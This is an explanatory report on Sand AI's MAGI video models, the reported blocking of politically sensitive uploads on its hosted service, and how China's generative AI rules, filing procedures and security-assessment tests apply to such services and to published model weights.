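# Sand AI's image filtering and China's content rules for generative AI

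## What is Sand AI, and what is known about its filtering?

Sand AI is a start-up, usually described as Beijing-based, that builds models for generating video. It publishes the weights (trained parameters) of its MAGI models for anyone to download. It also runs hosted services, websites where people generate video on the company's computers. Sand AI released MAGI-1 in April 2025, and the press reported that month that the hosted version blocked politically sensitive images.

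A company that offers such a service to the public in mainland China must follow the rules of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content and public generative AI services. The CAC reviews these services and adds them to a published list, a procedure called filing. Its main rules for them are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, which require providers to uphold the officially listed "core socialist values".

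### From MAGI-1 to MAGI-2 Preview

MAGI-1, described in the technical paper *MAGI-1* (Teng, Jia, Sun and colleagues, 2025), generates video in chunks of 24 frames, or one second each. Most large video models of early 2025 worked on a whole clip at once. Each chunk starts as random noise, which the model removes in steps. At point t, which runs from 0 to 1, the chunk is (1 − t) parts noise and t parts finished video, and the model estimates the direction from noise to finished video. Once a chunk is clean enough, but before it is finished, the model starts the next one, using all the earlier chunks as context. It can work on up to four chunks at once.

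This procedure handles text, images and existing video. If the user supplies only text, every chunk starts noisy. If the user supplies a video, it enters as clean chunks and the model continues from them. A still image becomes the first frame of the first chunk, and the model continues from there. Teng and colleagues gave image-to-video a larger share of the training because they think people usually start from a picture rather than text. An operator who wants to control what users make with MAGI-1 would therefore check the uploaded picture first.

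The published method already includes a step that analyzes the uploaded picture. Sand AI trained MAGI-1 on long, structured captions, but real users type short prompts or none, so a separate language model that can process images describes the upload and predicts how the scene will move. Teng and colleagues trained a smaller model of about 7 billion parameters to do this with less computation. They present the step only as a way to improve the video. It would also give an operator a written description of every upload to check, but nothing in their account indicates that Sand AI used it this way.

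MAGI-1 comes in two sizes, 4.5 billion and 24 billion parameters. Teng and colleagues ran the small model on a single RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and the large one on eight such cards. To fit the models on these cards, they stored numbers at lower precision and moved intermediate data to the computer's main memory. Streaming 480p video from the large model in real time took 24 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, with the first second of video appearing after about 2.4 seconds and each further second taking 0.98 seconds. ComfyUI Wiki (2025), a site for people who run image and video models on their own machines, recommended eight H100 or H800 chips for the full 24-billion-parameter model and four for a faster, compressed version.

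MAGI-1 was good enough for people to want it. On Physics-IQ, a test that gives a model three seconds of real footage and scores its prediction of the next five, it scored 56.02 out of 100, while the previous best was 29.50. Given only a single image, it scored 30.23, still higher than any other model in the comparison. In Sand AI's own blind comparisons, human raters put it slightly behind the commercial model Kling 1.6 and clearly ahead of Hailuo and HunyuanVideo.

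Its successor, MAGI-2 Preview, followed in August 2026 and is far larger. According to Sand AI's model card, *MAGI-2 Preview*, it has 114 billion parameters, of which 6 billion are active for each token (a small unit of the data the model processes). It makes ten-second clips with sound at up to 1080p, from a text prompt alone or with a still image. Sand AI released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, including commercially. The MAGI-1 code has the same licence, according to *MAGI-1*, an entry in Ecosyste.ms' index of open-source software.

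### What a download leaves out

When a user uploads a picture to a hosted service, the operator's software can reject it before it reaches the model, or check the finished video and withhold it. Both checks are separate from the model. A person who downloads the model's weights gets the numbers used to turn noise, text and a picture into video, plus any code the company published, but not a filter that the company keeps on its own server.

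The contents of the download support this. The *MAGI-2 Preview* card lists six components: the main model, a second model that raises the resolution, a text encoder from the Qwen family of language models, a decoder for sound and two for pictures. None of them is a content checker, and the licence would allow users to remove one if Sand AI had included it. Some filtering could still occur if users follow Sand AI's optional suggestion to have a language model of their choice expand their prompts, because that model may refuse some subjects.

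A model's weights can also restrict what it generates. If a developer leaves certain material out of the training data, the model will draw it badly or not at all. The service would then accept a user's picture and return a poor video instead of blocking the upload. This would be a weak barrier in MAGI-1, because the user's picture supplies the first frame and the model only has to continue it.

Teng and colleagues describe how they reduced tens of petabytes of raw video and images to a training set. They removed clips with poor exposure, too little or too much motion, shaky cameras, subtitles, logos or a narrator's face in the corner. They then removed duplicates and used a language model to look for bad cases that the earlier filters had missed. These steps all concern picture and motion quality, and they don't mention political content in their account of the data. This omission is only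 weak evidence that they removed none, since a company has little reason to advertise political filtering in an engineering paper.

A person who objects to the hosted filter can, in principle, avoid it by downloading the model. This was realistic for some people with MAGI-1, whose small version runs on a single expensive gaming card. By the end of May 2025, more than 3,000 GitHub users had starred the code, according to Ecosyste.ms, though a star is only a bookmark and doesn't show that someone ran the model. The 24-billion-parameter version, which produced the published test scores, was already too large for most private users to run.

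MAGI-2 Preview is much harder to run. It needs eight of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and a download of roughly 307 gigabytes. The small number of active parameters saves computation, but the machine still has to store all 114 billion. The model card offers no smaller version. ComfyUI Wiki's *MAGI-2 Preview* (2026) reports that at release there were no add-ons for running it in ComfyUI, the popular desktop program for such models. In August 2026, it was also not offered by any of the outside companies that run models for users of Hugging Face, the site that distributes the weights. Someone without the hardware can rent it by the hour, but that takes money and some technical skill, so most people will presumably use a website instead. This is an inference from the hardware requirements, not from a count of users. If it is right, the website operator's filter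 determines what most people can make with the model, even though anyone can download the weights for free.

### The evidence on the filter

The press reported in April 2025 that Sand AI's hosted MAGI-1 service blocked politically sensitive images. It is not known exactly which images were blocked or how the filter worked. It may have compared uploads with a stored set of pictures, used a model trained to recognise certain subjects, or searched a written description for banned words.

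It is also unclear why Sand AI blocks images, since the blocking alone fits more than one explanation. The CAC's rules are the obvious one, and a company with staff or investors in China has reason to be careful even where a rule does not strictly apply. But a company can also buy image moderation from a supplier and use it without changing the supplier's settings.

It also doesn't show how the downloaded model treats the same pictures. MAGI-1 would probably animate them like any others, given how it handles a first frame. A simple, direct test would be to submit the same set of images to the website and to a local copy and compare the results.

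### The terms of Gaga and VidMuse

Sand AI later launched two consumer products, Gaga and VidMuse, whose published terms show what the company reserves the right to do and under whose law it places itself. These are not the terms of the April 2025 MAGI-1 service, whose wording is not established, so they do not show what Sand AI told that service's users about filtering.

Users of Gaga, a video-generation website, contract with SandAI Pte. Limited, which has a postal address in Singapore, according to a copy of SandAI's *Term of Service* from October 2025. The support e-mail address has the same domain as the research address on the MAGI-1 paper, which ties the company to the laboratory. California law governs the contract, most disputes go to arbitration under American rules, and SandAI states that it controls and offers the service "from its facilities in the United States of America".

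In its terms, SandAI reserves the right, "but not the obligation", to review what users put in and what the service produces, using automated and manual tools. It may also screen, refuse or remove any content at its sole discretion, but says it does not generally monitor what users do. Operators of American websites often use similar wording because it lets them moderate without promising to. The terms are consistent with a filter like the one reported in April 2025, and also with having no filter.

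SandAI's accompanying *Acceptable Use Policy* for Gaga does cover political content. It bans using the service for political campaigns, for lobbying and for manipulating governments or elections. It also bans images of real people, "including celebrities or politicians", without their explicit consent. Users must not undermine democratic processes or institutions, a phrase unlikely to come from a company copying Chinese content rules. Neither document mentions Chinese law, the CAC or core socialist values, although users must obey "applicable laws" in general.

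This complicates testing Gaga for censorship. If the site refused a portrait of a Chinese leader, SandAI could point to its rule on politicians, which covers the leaders of every country. A tester would have to try politicians from several countries, and also pictures with no person in them, such as a flag or a map. Even then, the tester would need to interpret the results carefully, because SandAI also bans anything it finds objectionable in its sole judgment.

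VidMuse, which SandAI calls a "video creation agent", has nearly the same contract as Gaga. SandAI's *Terms of Service* (2025), dated 3 November, has the same contracting party, choice of California law and clause on reviewing content, but gives only an e-mail address for contact. The political bans in SandAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) for VidMuse match those for Gaga, again without mentioning Chinese law. According to SandAI's *Privacy Policy* (2025), VidMuse may pass work to other firms' models, including Gemini, Sora, Veo, Kling and Hailuo. Those firms apply their own filters, so a refusal on VidMuse may not come from Sand AI.

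It is unclear where SandAI is based. The same privacy policy gives its headquarters as Singapore, the terms say it operates from the United States, and it is usually described as a Beijing start-up. The group could have offices in all three places. But the contracts also look like lightly edited templates. The VidMuse terms, for example, open with a warning about an arbitration clause in Section 9, but the clause is in Section 8. The statement about operating from the United States may therefore be left over from someone else's contract, and it is poor evidence of where the engineers or servers are.

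SandAI appears to aim both products at users outside mainland China. People can sign in with Google or Discord accounts, pay in US dollars through Stripe or PayPal, and accept a contract in English. Google and Discord are blocked in mainland China. But SandAI does not exclude mainland users by name, and the Gaga policy page has a line in simplified Chinese advertising talking photographs and digital humans. That line may be meant for readers in Singapore, who use the same script. These details matter more than the choice of California law because the reach of the Interim Measures depends on whether a service is offered to the public in mainland China.

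## What do China's rules forbid, and which services do they cover?

The Interim Measures ban some content but do not expressly require a company to check what users upload. That duty comes from the older Deep Synthesis Provisions, which the CAC and two ministries issued in November 2022. Whether the Interim Measures apply depends on where the audience is, while the Deep Synthesis Provisions apply based on where a company uses the technology. For a company that develops models in Beijing and sells to foreigners, this difference could decide whether Chinese law requires a filter.

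### Banned content in the Interim Measures

The CAC and six other government bodies published the Interim Measures in July 2023. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, carries an English translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Under Article 2, the measures apply to services that use generative AI to produce text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China.

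Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold the core socialist values but does not list them. The Communist Party's list, adopted in 2012, has four values for the country (prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony), four for society (freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law) and four for the individual (patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship). Nobody could build a filter from these words alone, because most of them would fit just as well in a liberal democracy's constitution and their meaning in China depends on how the Party interprets them.

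The same clause also lists banned categories, which give a company more specific guidance. Content must not incite people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, endanger national security and interests, harm the nation's image, incite separatism, or undermine national unity and social stability. The list also includes terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred and discrimination, violence, obscenity, and "fake and harmful information". AGORA's translation omits the verb here, so its sentence doesn't forbid anything. The official answers to journalists' questions, which the Fushun Public Security Bureau reposted as *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, say that services "must not generate" such content.

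Article 4 does not name any specific picture, person, event or symbol. Obscene images are fairly easy to recognise, and websites in many countries refuse them. It is much harder to tell whether an animated portrait of a leader harms the nation's image, or whether a flag or a photograph of a protest undermines national unity. The company has to decide, and the article contains no test for doing so.

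Article 9 also makes a provider responsible for what its service generates, as a producer of online content, a term from the CAC's 2020 rules on such content. A company that runs a video generator therefore has a weaker case than a social network for saying that its users made the content, even when a user supplied the picture and the prompt.

Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to promptly stop generating or transmitting it and remove it, correct the problem by retraining the model or similar means, and report to the authorities. If the provider discovers that a user is breaking the law through the service, it must warn the user, limit functions, or suspend or end the user's service, and must also keep records and report to the authorities. The article does not specify how much a provider must do to detect illegal content or use.

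Article 21 leaves penalties mainly to other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can warn a company, criticise it publicly or order corrections. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. Violations can also lead to criminal liability.

### How the April 2023 draft changed

The CAC had published a stricter draft for comment in April 2023, available in English as DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The main changes that bear on content were these:

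| Matter | April draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values | Generated content must reflect them | Providers and users must uphold them |
| Accuracy | Content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Illegal content | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no deadline for retraining |
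| Identity | Users must give their real identity | No such rule |
| Security assessment | Before any service to the public | Only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where other laws set no penalty | None of its own |

Press coverage such as The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to "core values of socialism"* noted the softer tone. In *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, attributed this to public feedback and a more realistic view of what the technology could do. The change to the accuracy rule mattered a great deal because no developer could have guaranteed that a language model's output was always true.

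The rules on political content were not relaxed in the same way. The final list adds national security and the nation's image, and the final text adds a duty to report illegal content to the authorities. Article 14 still requires providers to stop generating illegal content, although Duan and colleagues count the removal of that duty among the relaxations. However, the final text limits its banned categories to content that laws and administrative regulations already prohibit, whereas the draft had a freestanding ban on anything that "may upset economic order or social order".

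Dropping the identity rule probably made little difference to image and video services, since the Deep Synthesis Provisions already had one.

### The duty to review uploads and results

The official Chinese text of those provisions is the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), in force since 10 January 2023. Article 23 defines deep synthesis as the use of deep learning, virtual reality and similar generative methods to make text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. This definition covers much more than deepfakes, and clearly includes a website that turns a still photograph into a video clip.

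The same article defines a provider as any organisation or person that offers a deep synthesis service. A technical supporter is one that gives such a service technical support, for instance by supplying its model. A company can be both a provider and a technical supporter.

Article 10 is the most direct legal basis for filtering. It requires providers to review both users' input data and the synthesis results, by technical or manual means. On an image-to-video site, the input is the uploaded picture and the result is the finished clip, so the article supports filtering both. It doesn't set an error rate or require the provider to reject a picture before generation starts.

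Article 10 also requires providers to maintain a feature database for recognising "illegal and harmful" information, set rules for adding entries, and keep logs. The Chinese word translated as "harmful" (不良) is closer to "undesirable", so the database has to cover some material that is not illegal. A provider that finds either kind must deal with it, keep records and report to the cyberspace authorities. It can warn the user, restrict functions, suspend the service or close the account. AGORA's unofficial translation, *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), mistakenly names the telecommunications department as the recipient of these reports.

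The review duty in Article 10 applies only to providers. Technical supporters have other duties, such as managing training data and, in some cases, assessing the security of their tools.

Two later measures add to these obligations. Since 1 September 2025, the first, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has required services to put a visible or audible label on generated content and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Banned content remains unlawful even if it is labelled.

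The second is the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), it adds an article on AI, raises fines and extends the law's effect abroad. A summary by the law firm Haynes Boone, *Strictest Amendment to China's Cyber Security Law in Effect*, adds that individuals face broader personal liability. Article 21 of the Interim Measures takes its penalties from this law, so the amendment can make a breach of the Measures more expensive without any change to them. China still had no comprehensive AI law in October 2026, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), although one had been on the government's legislative plan since 2023.

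### A service open to the mainland public

If anyone in mainland China can open an account and generate video, both sets of rules apply. Services with a narrower audience are harder to classify, because the Interim Measures do not define "the public". In *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, Sun and Zeng asked whether the draft Measures would cover a service licensed to one company for in-house use, or one open only to certain public institutions.

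The final text exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023) concludes that products for businesses may also be exempt, but DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* warns that "public within the PRC" is interpreted very broadly. A company that sells to thousands of small firms through an ordinary website would be unwise to rely on the exemption.

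A video service isn't exempt from the Interim Measures just because film-makers use it. Under Article 2, special state rules for news publishing, film production and artistic creation take precedence where they exist. Another group of lawyers at Han Kun, 解, 任 and 周 (2026), go further in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, writing that the Measures don't apply to those activities.

The rules apply to a company incorporated abroad if its audience is in the mainland. Under Article 20, the CAC can have other agencies take "technical measures" against a service from outside the mainland that breaks the rules, which Duan and colleagues take to mean blocking the website or app. They add that a mainland company that builds a foreign AI service into its own product must itself comply, and can face penalties if it doesn't. The likely sanction for a foreign company with no one in China is therefore losing access to the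 market, but a company with a parent or staff in Beijing has more to lose.

### A service offered only abroad

If a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary runs a video site for foreigners and blocks mainland users, the Interim Measures should not apply, because the site isn't offered to the mainland public. Susan Ning, head of compliance at the Chinese law firm King & Wood Mallesons, took this view in Asian Legal Business' *As Chinese AI apps sweep overseas markets*, published in November 2024. She explained that whether a company must file a model depends on whether it offers Chinese audiences a service with influence over public opinion, so a service exclusively for foreign users is "theoretically" outside the requirement.

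Much depends on the word "exclusively". Sun and Zeng read the draft as covering any service that the mainland public could access, wherever the provider was, and the final text also focuses on the public inside China. An English contract and dollar prices, like those of Sand AI's later products, don't by themselves stop someone in Shanghai from signing up. Blocking mainland addresses and phone numbers would make the company's position much safer.

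The Deep Synthesis Provisions could reach further. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's text, Article 2 applies them to anyone who uses deep synthesis technology within the territory of China to provide internet information services. The article does not mention the public or where the users are. Read literally, it covers a team in Beijing that runs a video model on servers there, even if all its customers live in Canada. AGORA's translation omits the territorial phrase, so the provisions appear to apply worldwide.

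Sun and Zeng offer some support for the literal reading. They write that earlier Chinese rules, including those on deep synthesis, do not usually depend on who the intended recipients are, and they treat the draft's focus on the public as a departure. But they were comparing individuals, businesses and the public, and did not discuss services with no users in China. Similarly, the summary by 解 and colleagues says that the Interim Measures cover services for the public in China, while the Deep Synthesis Provisions cover services provided in China.

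There are good arguments for a narrower reading. "Within the territory" may describe where the company provides the service as well as where it runs the software, and a site that only foreigners can use is arguably not a service provided in China. Article 9 also supports this reading, because it requires providers to verify users through mobile numbers, identity card numbers, business registration codes or the state's online identity system, and a customer in Canada has only the first of these. In Ning's account, filing also depends on a service having a Chinese audience, although she was discussing generative AI services and did not address Article 10's review duty.

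Newer rules don't settle the matter. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, notes that the 2026 measures on human-like AI companions apply to services for the "public within the territory of the PRC". This wording may mean that the CAC now cares mainly about domestic audiences. But it also shows that the CAC can limit rules to services for the public in China when it wants to, and the Deep Synthesis Provisions contain no such limit.

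The literal reading fits the words of Article 2 better, so a company that operates its service from Beijing has a legal reason to filter for foreign users too. That reason is much weaker if the foreign subsidiary runs the service with its own staff and on servers outside the mainland. If the Singapore service is outside the provisions' territorial scope, supplying its model should not make the Beijing parent subject to them as a technical supporter. The provisions define a technical supporter as one that supports a "deep synthesis service", and Article 2 limits that term to services within its territorial scope.

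Who operates the service, and where, therefore matters more than the name on the contract. Such structures are not unusual. The AI company MiniMax's Hong Kong listing document, for example, lists subsidiaries in Shanghai and Beijing that develop its models and others in Singapore that operate products. This division makes the narrower reading easier to argue, but it doesn't show who runs the servers.

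### Published weights

The Interim Measures regulate services, and a file of model weights may not count as one. Among other duties, a provider must sign agreements with registered users, handle complaints, maintain a stable service and stop generation when it finds illegal content. These duties make sense only for a company that keeps running the model, because a developer cannot, for example, stop generation on someone else's computer.

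Commentators disagree about whether the rules cover open models. Sun and Zeng listed a model that is "ready to download and install" among the unclear cases under the draft. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes the Interim Measures as applying to both open and closed models. This is certainly right about services built on either kind, but it doesn't follow that publishing a model's weights is itself a service. Open Legal Blog Archive's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (2023) interprets "provider" broadly, so that the term could cover developers who make their technology available for others to deploy in China, as well as the businesses that deploy it. Article 22 gives this interpretation some support because it includes services offered through programming interfaces "and other means".

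The comparison with a programming interface is not very close, though, because a company that offers an interface still runs the model and can refuse a request, while the publisher of weights has given up that control. The research exemption also supports the case of developers who publish a model without offering a service to the mainland public. The rules are more naturally read as placing responsibility on whoever turns the weights into such a service. Anyone who put MAGI-1 on a public website in Shanghai would become the provider and would need to filter it, even though the download came without a filter.

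The Deep Synthesis Provisions come closer to covering the weights. Article 15 requires both providers and technical supporters to conduct a security assessment, or hire a professional body to do it, when they supply "models, templates and other tools" that can generate or edit faces, voices, or special objects or scenes that may involve national security or the nation's image. A general video model can do all of this. If a mainland service uses the model, the model's developer could count as a technical supporter and owe an assessment, but would still not have to review uploads under Article 10. It is unclear whether merely posting the weights for anyone to download counts as "technical support". The argument that it does is stronger if the developer has a contract with the service or helps it run the model.

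Chinese scholars and officials are now discussing direct controls on open weights. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a three-tier proposal by Chen Bing of Nankai University. Developers of basic models would go through a filing process, frontier models would face security assessments and export controls, and the most sensitive models would mostly stay closed. As of August 2026, none of this was in legislation. According to the paper, the dangers raised in the debate include biological and chemical weapons and the discovery of software vulnerabilities, which are very different from the political images at issue in Sand AI's hosted service.

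## What must a service show the regulator, and what happens if it fails?

Before a company opens a video generator to the public in mainland China, it normally has to give the CAC its test results, a list of blocked keywords, and accounts that officials can use to try the service. A model can fail the tests by refusing too much or too little. A company that skips the process risks having its service removed from app stores or shut down by the CAC.

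### Algorithm filing, service filing and registration

Three procedures with similar names apply to AI services, and one product may need two of them. The table is based on the Guangzhou city government's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, and CAC's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

| | Algorithm filing | Filing of a generative AI service | Registration |
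|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | An algorithm and the product that uses it | A public service and its model | An application that calls a model already filed |
| Where the company applies | The CAC's national website | The provincial office, which passes it to the national CAC | The local office |
| Assessment report | A self-assessment of the algorithm | A full security assessment | None |
| Result | An algorithm filing number | A filing number and a place on the CAC's list | A separate "online number" |

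Algorithm filing, the oldest of these, dates from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. A company has ten working days after launch to complete it. Han Kun lawyers 解 and 赵 (2023) wrote in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that filing usually took two to three months because officials often asked for corrections. The Deep Synthesis Provisions extend the duty to technical supporters, so a developer that only supplies a model to a mainland service may need to file too.

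The Interim Measures mention only algorithm filing and a security assessment. The CAC developed the separate filing for generative AI services in practice. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, written by the pseudonymous Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, draws on 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through this separate filing. One of them explained that "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." The lawyers considered algorithm filing largely a formality and the generative AI filing much harder. An algorithm filing number on a website therefore does not prove that the CAC has tested what the model generates.

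The duty to file depends on whether a service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", a phrase that none of the AI rules defines. The lawyers 解 and 赵 turn to rules from 2018, which list forums, blogs, chat rooms, short video, live streaming and similar services. The 2018 rules also cover any other service that gives the public a channel for expression or could mobilise people for a particular activity. They advise reading the phrase broadly, so that a service may qualify if it is open to unspecified users or if people can post or comment on it. On this reading, a video generator on an open website would probably qualify even without a public gallery.

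### From the provincial office to the published list

Suppose a company in Guangzhou wants to launch a website that animates photographs. According to the city's guide, it first gets a filing form from the provincial cyberspace office. It then carries out its own security assessment and collects the other documents, including the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for labelling training data, the blocked keywords and the test questions.

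The company must also supply two kinds of test account, one with its added content checks and one without them. The second kind lets officials see the model's unfiltered output.

The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the service. If it finds problems, the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model and resubmits. Once satisfied, the office sends the application to the national CAC, which does its own document and technical reviews. Successful applicants receive a number and are added to the published list, while unsuccessful ones have to start the filing again. Once the service is online, the company must display the model's name and number prominently or on the product's details page.

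The process was less settled in 2024. Some of Bit Wise's sources believed provincial offices ran their own tests, while others believed the offices only forwarded documents. Some lawyers reported that the CAC had hired outside bodies to do the testing. A company could go through several rounds of retraining before officials were satisfied. One lawyer said it wasn't really possible to fail, because a company could always adjust its model and try again, but some companies might be stuck repeating this for a long time.

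Scholars disagree about whether this is a licence. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who describes companies as merely registering their assessments with local offices, and Matt Sheehan, who writes that regulators treated the process more like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. The steps in the Guangzhou guide fit Sheehan's description better, because officials test the model and can refuse to issue a number.

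### The security assessment

The tests come from the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. SAMR's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is an English translation of the standard, which the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) issued with one other body. The standard grew out of TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), or TC260-003, a technical document from the national committee on cybersecurity standards. The "T" in GB/T means the standard is recommended, but its stated purposes include supporting the filing process, so an applicant would be unwise to ignore it.

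The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern core socialist values and largely repeat the banned categories in the Interim Measures. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including the use of their likeness. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful content in sensitive fields such as medicine.

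To test for these risks, a company prepares a keyword library and three sets of questions:

| Material | Minimum size | Minimum coverage | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | 200 for each core-values risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination | None |
| Content test questions | 2,000 | 50 for each core-values or discrimination risk and 20 for each other risk | At least 90% of sampled outputs contain none of the 31 risks |
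| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 20 for each core-values or discrimination risk | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model must answer | 500 | 20 for each of 13 subjects | The model refuses no more than 5% |

The company must update the keywords at least weekly and the questions at least monthly. Most of these figures are in an appendix of reference methods, and the 90% mark is also in the main text. TC260 had already set the same sizes and pass marks in 2024.

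The questions that a model must answer cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A company therefore can't pass by blocking everything that touches on Chinese politics or history. Specialised models may leave out subjects outside their field if the company adds those subjects to the questions the model must refuse. The developer of a tool for animating product photographs could use this exception to refuse all political subjects, but the exception would be harder to justify for a general video generator like MAGI-1.

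The 90% mark applies to the model's direct output, before any other processing, which is how SAMR defines model-generated content. A company therefore shouldn't be able to pass by adding an output filter to a model that falls short, which helps explain why officials want an account without the added checks. The model has to meet the mark through its training, and some of the effect of that training would remain in the weights if the company later published them.

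If a company tests the minimum number of questions, human reviewers check the outputs from 1,000 content questions, and software checks the outputs from another sample of 1,000. At least 900 outputs must be clean in each check. The model must also refuse at least 285 of 300 questions from the must-refuse set, and no more than 15 of 300 from the must-answer set.

Suppose the reviewers find 930 of 1,000 outputs clean (93%) and the software finds 945 of 1,000 clean (94.5%). The model refuses 288 of 300 must-refuse questions (96%) and 12 of 300 must-answer questions (4%), so it passes all four tests. The company then makes the model more cautious, and it refuses 297 must-refuse questions (99%) and 24 must-answer questions (8%). The model now fails because it refuses too many must-answer questions.

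Failing an item does not automatically mean the application is rejected. Under TC260's 2024 document, a company that failed some items would report that it "partially" met the requirements and explain why. It could show that a different measure worked equally well, or present a plan for meeting the requirement later. If the company did the assessment itself, its legal representative and the people responsible for the assessment and its legal part had to sign the report. The 2025 standard has no rule for combining the items into an overall verdict, so the officials reviewing the application decide.

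### What the tests ask of image and video services

The standard is worded for chatbots, with "questions" that a model "answers", but it also applies to images, audio and video. Only one of the four materials, the keyword library, is purely text. A service can compare keywords with a prompt or a written description of an upload, but it can't recognise a flag in a photograph with keywords alone. The standard sets no minimum size for a collection of banned images.

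TC260's 2024 document did not tie the test questions to any type of output. The 2025 standard requires all three sets to cover every type of content the service generates and every language it supports, so a video service must test video clips. But the standard does not specify whether the test requests must include uploaded pictures. A company could arguably comply by using only typed prompts, even though users of an image-to-video service start from a picture.

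The 2025 standard also sets stricter requirements for video developers' training data. Companies must filter all of it for illegal and undesirable content. Assessors then check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text, images or video, by hand, and 96% of them must be clean. They also check at least 10% of each type with software, and 98% of those items must be clean. In 2024, the 4,000 items were drawn from all the training data combined, so a developer using several types could have checked far fewer video clips.

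The Deep Synthesis Provisions already require providers to review user input, and the standard lists keywords and classifiers (models that sort content into categories) as possible methods. Providers must also publish a rule for suspending users who repeatedly enter illegal or undesirable material. TC260 previously set the limit at three such inputs in a row or five in a day, but the 2025 standard lets each provider choose its own.

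This input check has no pass mark. According to the Chinese text of the standard, assessors look for a description of the mechanism in the company's technical documents, check the published rule and interview the staff who monitor the service. They do not have to measure how many banned pictures the filter misses or how many harmless ones it blocks. The refusal tests might reveal some excessive blocking, but the standard does not specify whether a block by a separate filter counts as a refusal by the model.

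### Filing numbers and Sand AI's status

By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered 955 applications, according to the CAC. The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Filings grew by two thirds in ten months, and registrations more than doubled. Many companies evidently prefer to build on a model that someone else has filed, which spares them the assessment report. The CAC does not publish unsuccessful submissions, so these totals don't show how hard it is to pass.

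Foreign companies can also file, as can services that run on users' own devices. The law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (July 2026) reports that seven phone services had completed filing by 15 July, including Apple's and Samsung's. The 2025 standard requires a service that runs on the user's device to include a module there that checks outputs against keywords and updates itself when the device is online. The MAGI-2 Preview download has no comparable component.

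It is unclear whether a Sand AI model is on the CAC's list. Anyone checking would need to search for the Beijing company's registered Chinese name, because the list may not include "Sand AI" or the Singapore company named in the Gaga and VidMuse contracts. An entry would be good evidence that Sand AI had offered, or planned to offer, a service to the mainland public. The lack of an entry would not prove a violation, because a service only for foreign users may not require filing, and an application could still be under review.

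A company can also launch abroad while it waits for approval in China, and Bit Wise thought some might do so. Such a company might already have a filter designed for the Chinese tests. There is no evidence that Sand AI followed this strategy.

VidMuse would have particular difficulty entering the mainland market in its present form. Registration is open only to applications that call filed models, and VidMuse can pass work to foreign models. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Fangda Partners, write in *China Trends and Developments* that the CAC also tends to review products more cautiously if they rely on foreign services or infrastructure, because such services often lack the controls on sensitive content that China requires.

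### Enforcement

The CAC began a campaign against the misuse of AI in April 2026. According to its 6 July statement on the first phase, carried in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products. They had also removed more than 6 million pieces of illegal information and acted against more than 26,000 accounts.

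The CAC named four main problems: missing filings or registrations, weak safety checks and filtering, poisoned training data, and missing labels on generated content. It did not say how many cases fell under each, or name any service it had penalised, so the figures don't show how often officials punished video apps over labels.

Political content was not one of the four problems. However, some may be among the "illegal information" that officials removed, and a service could count as having weak filtering if it let political material through. The CAC's plans for the second phase cover false information, violent and vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors and paid online manipulation, but don't mention political content by name.

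A month-long campaign by the National Radio and Television Administration, the broadcasting regulator, came closer to politics. From 1 January 2026, it targeted AI-altered videos of television dramas based on China's classic novels, history, revolution and heroes. According to Merits & Tree's January 2026 issue, the grounds included distorting the spirit of the original works, promoting "wrong values" and misrepresenting Chinese culture, as well as violence and vulgarity. The regulator told video platforms to remove the clips and act against the accounts that posted them. The campaign dealt with published videos, whereas the reported Sand AI filter blocks a user before a video is made.

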